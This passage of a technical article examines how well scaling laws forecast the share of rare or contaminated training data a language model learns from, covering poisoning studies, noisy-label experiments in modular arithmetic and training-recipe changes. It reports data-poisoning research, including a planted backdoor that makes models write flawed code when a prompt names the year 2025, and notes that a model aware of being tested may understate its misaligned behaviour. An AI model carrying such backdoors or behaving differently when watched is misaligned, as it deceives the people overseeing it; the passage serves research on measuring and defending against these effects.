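Leaving embeddings out of the parameter counts makes the forecast worse, so the way of counting parameters does not explain its error. Embeddings are the tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers, and they make up much of a small language model. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the smaller Pythia model has 70.4 million parameters, 18.9 million of them outside the embeddings, and that the larger one has 405 million, 302 million of them outside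 the embeddings. Without embeddings, the larger model is 16 times the size of the smaller one instead of about six times.

| Point on the accuracy curve | Share at 70 million parameters | Forecast for 410 million, all parameters | Forecast without embeddings | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clear rise | 30% | 15–18% | 5–7% | 30–40% |
| Half of the facts | 43% | 24–28% | 8–11% | 30–40% |

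The fourth column exaggerates the problem, because an exponent fitted with one way of counting parameters should not be used with another. It still shows how sensitive a threshold forecast can be to a choice that matters little for loss. Lourie and colleagues compared six ways of counting parameters in models as small as 4 million parameters and found that each gave a reasonable formula for the loss.

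The law therefore predicts the correct direction of change and, with a careful choice of starting point, comes close to the measured threshold. It is not accurate enough to justify the second digit of 0.21%. Gu and colleagues repeated only the 70-million-parameter runs with different seeds, so the uncertainty in the 410-million-parameter threshold is unknown.

### When the rare data are harmful

Larger models can learn from rarer examples, which is useful when those examples are wanted but a weakness when they are harmful. If the 320,000 biographies were false and nothing in the web text contradicted them, the same law would give the share of harmful data a model can tolerate. A model with 70 million parameters would not learn the biographies until their share reached about 30%, while a model with 7 billion would start to learn them at 0.1–0.2%. The tolerable share would fall towards zero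 as models grew.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found a trend in that direction. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were harmful. The harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests in one experiment, politically biased answers about Joe Biden in another, and programs with a security flaw that appeared only if the prompt gave the year as 2025 in the third.

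Bowen and colleagues used another language model to score harmful behaviour, and subtracted the score each model had before fine-tuning. They then estimated how the change in score varied with the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between model families and between shares of harmful data.

| Harmful examples | Change in score per unit of log size | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
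| Answers to dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Flawed code | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in model size raises the score for dangerous requests by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend for flawed code could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis gave no clear sign that the trends weaken at lower shares of harmful data, but the lowest nonzero share tested was 0.5%.

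These experiments measured harm at fixed shares and did not test for a threshold. If harm rises with both size and share, the share that causes a given amount of harm must fall as models grow, but it could fall smoothly, without a threshold at any size. Part of the trend may also be due to larger models' greater ability. The scores for dangerous requests depend on how specific and convincing an answer is, so a more capable model can score higher even if it is no more willing to help.

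The trend is not universal, as larger Gemma-2 models were less susceptible to the dangerous requests and the political bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the smallest Gemma-2 is unusually vulnerable or because of how Google trained the family.

Results for contaminated pretraining also vary. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of planted trigger documents was enough to poison models of every size, which fits the pattern of a falling tolerable share. By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that models learned from planted public comments to favour some products, people or other entities over others, and that the effect was roughly the same at all sizes straight after pretraining. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the model with 65 million parameters kept about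 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. A forecast from the smallest model would therefore have overestimated the harm in the larger ones.

Whether a threshold rises or falls therefore depends on which data are rare, whether other data contradict them, and what training comes afterwards. Experimenters have to measure the direction for each kind of contamination, because neither the biographies nor the harmful fine-tuning data provide a general rule.

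### Stating the forecast

Forecasts of loss have been much more accurate than the threshold forecast above. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a formula for models of particle collisions, fitted to runs that used up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The formula predicted the loss of five later models, trained with up to 113 times as much compute, to within 0.7%. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports errors below 1% for language models with up to 7 billion parameters trained on new mixtures of high- and low-quality text.

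That kind of accuracy does not carry over to thresholds. In the 410-million-parameter runs at r = 20%, the web-text loss was 2.687 with 720,000 biographies and 2.688 with 800,000. The losses differed by only 0.04%, but one model had learned most of its biographies and the other almost none. A forecast of general loss could be correct to within 1% and still not indicate which of these outcomes to expect.

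For the same reason, small models can be poor guides to the value of a data source. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's score on a rare subject may have little or no relation to a large model's. Below the threshold, a small model scores near zero whether the biographies are good or bad.

A useful forecast gives a range that includes uncertainty about the formula. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that, for loss, uncertainty about an exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. For the critical odds, an error of δ in the exponent changes the forecast by a factor of s^δ, where s is the ratio of the model sizes. The two exponents for the biographies differ by 0.131, so their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4 for a model ten times larger, 1.8 for one 100 times larger and 3.3 for one 10,000 times larger. The exponent may also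 change over the extrapolated range, as Halder and colleagues found for the damage from poisoned text.

The forecast should also say which larger models it has already predicted and how large the errors were. For the biographies, the only such test is the one at 410 million parameters, where the formula gave 24–28% for the share at which the model knows half of the facts, and the measured value was between 30% and 40%. Choosing the exponent to match that measurement gives 0.85 to 1.10, below both published values. Extrapolating from 43% at 70 million parameters with every exponent from 0.85 to 1.283 gives the following forecast:

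- With ample training, a 7-billion-parameter model should learn half of the 320,000 biographies once they make up somewhere between 0.2% and 1.5% of its training tokens.
- The formula's one test on a larger model gave a threshold that was slightly too low.
- The test covered a sixfold increase in size, and the forecast covers a hundredfold increase, which is 2.6 times as far on a logarithmic scale.

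The upper end of this range is more than seven times the lower end. A developer who wants the model to learn the biographies should plan for at least 1.5%. If the biographies were harmful, a safer limit would be well below 0.2%, because a model learns some of the facts before it knows half of them.

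## When the data mix, optimiser or training recipe changes

A forecast from a scaling ladder assumes that the larger model is trained with the same recipe as the small ones. But its data mix, optimiser or later training stages may differ, and any of these differences can change the critical fraction.

### Shared exponents, separate thresholds

Very different systems can share the same critical exponents, a phenomenon physicists call universality. Randomly filled grids are a standard example. Here p is the chance that a site (or, in the last row, a link between neighbouring sites) is filled, and size is the side length L.

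| Grid | Filled at random | Neighbours per site | Threshold in p | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | Sites | 6 | 0.5 | 4/3 |
| Square | Sites | 4 | 0.593 | 4/3 |
| Honeycomb | Sites | 3 | 0.697 | 4/3 |
| Square | Links | 4 | 0.5 | 4/3 |

Near the threshold, the connected clusters are much larger than the gap between neighbouring sites, so the local layout doesn't affect how fast the transition narrows. But clusters spread less easily when each site has fewer neighbours, so more sites must be filled to connect one side of the grid to the other.

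Some simple learners behave in the same way. When errors are spread evenly across the possible wrong answers, the voting learner's threshold rises with the number of possible wrong answers, but ν stays at 2.

For systems that share their exponents, the scaling form becomes

m(ε, N) = N^(−β/ν) F( b(ε − ε_c) N^(1/ν) ).

These systems all share the same exponents and function F, apart from the units of m. The critical fraction ε_c and the constant b, which sets how steep the curves are, differ between systems. A data collapse therefore gives ε_c only for the family of runs that produced the curves, just as measuring the threshold of the square grid, however precisely, does not give the threshold of the triangular grid.

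Universality would still save work, because if a new recipe had the same ν and F as the old one, runs at a single size could provide both b and the new ε_c. But different recipes may not share exponents. Nadler and Fink's estimates of ν varied widely between binary networks, though perhaps partly because the networks were small.

### Wrong answers in modular addition

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) mapped how a network's tolerance for wrong labels depends on its training recipe. The task was modular addition with p = 97, which has 9,409 possible questions. They put between 10% and 90% of the questions in the training set and replaced between 0% and 90% of the training labels with random ones. They call the share of replaced labels ε, which is almost the same as the flip rate because there are 97 possible answers.

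Their standard network had 500 hidden neurons and trained for 2,000 steps. They repeated the map with different amounts of weight decay and of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons at each training step. With half the questions in the training set and 35% of the labels replaced, changing the weight decay alone gave four different outcomes.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on new questions | Agreement with training labels | Outcome |
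|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Learns the rule and memorises the wrong labels |
| 5 | Near 100% | 70–90% | Corrects some of the wrong labels |
| 15 | Near 100% | About 65% | Corrects almost all of them |
| 20 | Chance | Chance | Learns the rule, then loses it |

At a weight decay of 20, the network reached 100% accuracy on new questions. Its weights then kept shrinking towards zero, and its accuracy collapsed. Someone who tested only this setting might attribute the collapse to the incorrect labels, so each recipe needs its own control run on clean data.

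The boundary between generalising and merely memorising also moved. Networks with more training questions tolerated more wrong labels, and stronger weight decay let them generalise from fewer questions. Moderate dropout helped in a similar way, but very high dropout left too few active neurons to learn either the rule or the labels.

These effects depended on the rest of the recipe:

- The standard network minimised squared error. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, it needed much more regularisation (measures such as weight decay and dropout that discourage memorising), and it corrected wrong labels only in a narrow range of weight decay.
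- Each neuron in the standard network squared its input. With ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, even moderate dropout made the network fail.
- The collapse at high weight decay occurred only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter.
- Smaller batches made the network correct more of the wrong labels.

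Doshi and colleagues also increased the width from 500 to 5,000 neurons. This made generalisation slightly worse with squaring neurons but much better with ReLU neurons. Whether tolerance rises or falls with size can therefore depend on the type of neuron, and a trend measured across model sizes with one type could be reversed for the other.

Replacing addition with multiplication left the map almost the same. Apart from questions that contain a zero, multiplying modulo a prime p is equivalent to adding exponents modulo p − 1, so the network faces nearly the same problem with the numbers relabelled.

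Most of these maps come from one network size, and Doshi and colleagues defined the boundaries by fixed cut-offs, such as 90% accuracy on new questions. The maps therefore show the failure point for networks of that size, which may differ from ε_c. They are still good evidence that the failure point changes with the training recipe.

A newer experiment on the same 9,409 questions shows how far the contamination limit can move. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks at seven noise levels with 15 seeds each. Accuracy on new questions fell from almost 100% with clean labels to 93% with 5% wrong labels, 55% with 10% and 21% with 15%.

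| | Doshi and colleagues | Swaroop |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the training set | 50% | 30% |
| Hidden neurons | 500 | 256 |
| Type of neuron | Squaring | ReLU |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0 to 20 | 1 |
| Accuracy on new questions | Near 100% with 35% wrong labels, for weight decay of 0 to 15 | 55% with 10% wrong labels, 0.4% with 30% |

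Swaroop's networks fell to 50% accuracy at about 11% wrong labels (by interpolation), less than a third of the level that Doshi and colleagues' network tolerated. The amount of clean data probably explains part of the gap. Swaroop's training set had about 2,500 correct answers at 10% wrong labels, while Doshi and colleagues' had about 3,100 even at 35%. But the two training recipes differ in at least six ways, so we cannot tell from the published results how much each difference contributed.

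### Rules that survive inside failing networks

Swaroop's failing networks had learned most of the rule. Networks that solve modular addition usually represent each number by its position on waves of several frequencies, and each hidden neuron specialises in one frequency. Swaroop found the dominant frequency and phases in each neuron's weights, then replaced the weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and phases. This raised the score of networks trained with 30% wrong labels from 0.4% to 95.8%. Swaroop also applied the procedure to random weights, to exclude the possibility that it creates the rule by itself.

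*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found a hidden rule at much higher label noise. Liu and Lu used p = 113 and put half of the questions in the training set. After training, they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. Even with 80% wrong labels, the part they kept answered new questions almost perfectly, while the discarded part mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

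The contamination limit of these networks therefore depends on which order parameter is measured. In Swaroop's recipe, output accuracy fails at around 11% wrong labels, but the accuracy of the rule extracted from the network is still high at 30%, the highest level tested. Changing the recipe so that this rule controls the output could raise the threshold for output accuracy a lot without cleaner data.

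Both extraction methods rely on knowing in advance that the solution consists of waves. Liu and Lu also tried to separate the rule from the memorised labels without this knowledge, but accuracy improved less, which suggests that the rule is spread across many neurons that also store wrong labels. Extracting a hidden rule from a language model would probably be harder still, because researchers seldom know what form the solution takes.

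Liu and Lu's results also show how weight decay can distort a comparison between sizes. At a fixed noise level, the error on new questions rose as networks approached the size at which they could just fit every training label, including the wrong ones, then fell in larger networks. This pattern, called double descent, appeared with the optimisers Adam, AdamW and Muon. Stronger weight decay moved the peak in error to larger networks.

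If the model sizes tested span the turning point, accuracy at a fixed ε would therefore fall and then rise with size, which the simple scaling form does not allow. Two teams using the same sizes but different weight decay could even see opposite trends.

### Why data sets are easier to rank

Comparisons between data sets transfer across model sizes much better. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different data sets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and data-selection algorithms chose the other four. They measured each model's loss on six sets of test text.

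Across the ten data sets, the losses of the 57-million-parameter models correlated strongly with those of the largest models, which used 175 times as much compute. This was true even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and it generally weakened as the gap in model size grew.

If the small and large models' results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that the small models pick the better of two random data sets is

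½ + arcsin(r)/π.

That is 77% for r = 0.75, 86% for r = 0.9 and 90% for r = 0.95. Most of the wrong choices are between two data sets of nearly equal quality, so they do little harm.

The ranking of corpora can also stay the same when the recipe changes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of open model recipes and public text corpora, with one recipe and one corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025. The sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and a fixed effect for each corpus explained 88% of the variance in the models' scores on ten benchmarks. A better corpus therefore tended to help by a similar amount under any recipe.

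A recipe change that improves the results from two data sets equally does not affect which data set is better, but it does move the contamination threshold. Suppose the order parameter is the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to its strongest rival's, so the model's answer switches where the order parameter reaches zero. As an invented example, let it equal 2 − 4ε at contamination level ε under an old optimiser, so the answer switches at ε = 50%. If a new optimiser adds 0.6 at every contamination level, the switch moves to 65%.

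### How frontier recipes change

Recipes for frontier models improve quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute is no longer enough to judge a model's capability.

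We can use the law for learning biographies to estimate roughly how much one year of such progress could change a threshold, if we assume that a better recipe has the same effect as a larger model under the old recipe. Compute grows roughly as the square of model size, so a sixfold gain in efficiency is equivalent to a model 2.4 times larger. With the measured exponent of 1.152, the critical odds then fall by a factor of 2.8. The choice between the two published exponents changes the critical odds by less than this, even for a model 100 times larger.

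The data mix may matter most. In Patel and Han's experiments, better corpora made training 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 times for better model recipes. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Han suggest that data quality could matter less for larger models, which have more spare capacity, but they did not test this.

They also note that frontier models train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. A change that large could shift the critical fraction substantially, as it does for the hidden direction.

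### Training stages after pretraining

A threshold measured at the end of pretraining may not apply to the finished model. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

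Pretraining loss can also get worse without lasting harm. For example, changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining can raise the loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. If contaminated and clean runs end with different learning-rate schedules, part of the measured damage may disappear after reinforcement learning.

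Other damage remains but does not show up in tests on new questions. In Doshi and colleagues' experiment, the network trained without weight decay answered nearly all new questions correctly but still gave the memorised wrong answers to the contaminated training questions. Deleting the neurons with the least wave-like weights removed most of these errors and left the learned rule intact. Accuracy on new questions was high before and after the deletion, so an experimenter has to test the contaminated questions separately.

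Model size may also affect how much of the contamination's effect later training removes. In the experiment with planted public comments, instruction tuning removed more of the effect from the larger models. Kaplan presents preliminary evidence of a similar trend in four Claude models that went through later training together. 机器之心 reports that their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. The largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so its score may understate its misaligned behaviour outside tests.

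Later training stages can add their own contamination. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. Kaplan warns that a scoring fault in even one can amplify misaligned behaviour when training optimises hard for the score, and links faulty environments to some recently reported incidents. A limit on contamination in the pretraining data does not cover these faults.

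### Measuring how far the threshold moves

A developer can estimate the effect of a new recipe with small training runs.

1. List every difference between the recipe of the ladder and that of the planned model, including the data sources, tokens per parameter, optimiser, weight decay, batch size and later training stages.
2. Change one ingredient at a time, at two sizes far apart. Retune the learning rate after each change.
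3. Find the value of ε at which half of the runs succeed under the old and new recipes, and subtract one from the other.
4. Make all the changes together at the larger of the two sizes, and compare the result with the sum of the separate shifts.
5. Repeat the most important measurements after the later training stages.

Two sizes are necessary because the 50% level can move for two reasons. If both recipes have the same ν, the shift at size N is

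(change in ε_c) + c N^(−1/ν).

The constant c reflects a change in the steepness of the curves, and its effect shrinks as models grow. With ν = 2, the effect is a quarter as large in a model 16 times larger, so the change in ε_c is (4s₂ − s₁)/3, where s₁ is the shift at the smaller size and s₂ is the shift at the larger size.

Suppose the ladder forecasts ε_c = 0.40 ± 0.03 for a model 16 times the larger test size, and three changes produce the following invented shifts.

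| Ingredient changed | Shift at the smaller size | Shift at the larger size | Estimated change in ε_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Data mix | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Optimiser | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.05 |

The optimiser calls for more caution than the formula suggests, because its effect doubled between the two sizes. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithmic changes that help little or even do harm in small runs but help more as compute grows. If the shift doubles again over the next 16-fold increase in size, it will reach 0.08, so 0.08 is a safer value than 0.05.

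The three separate shifts at the larger test size add up to +0.07. If making all the changes together moves the threshold by +0.12, the ingredients interact, and the unexplained 0.05 is another source of error. Treating all these errors as independent gives a total of

√(0.03² + 0.06² + 0.04² + 0.08² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.12.

The forecast for the new recipe is then 0.40 ± 0.12, four times as uncertain as the forecast for the old one. If the shifts could all push the threshold in the same direction, the developer should add them directly, which gives ± 0.26. Rebuilding the ladder with the new recipe would remove most of this extra uncertainty. This is worth the compute if the planned contamination level falls inside the wider range.
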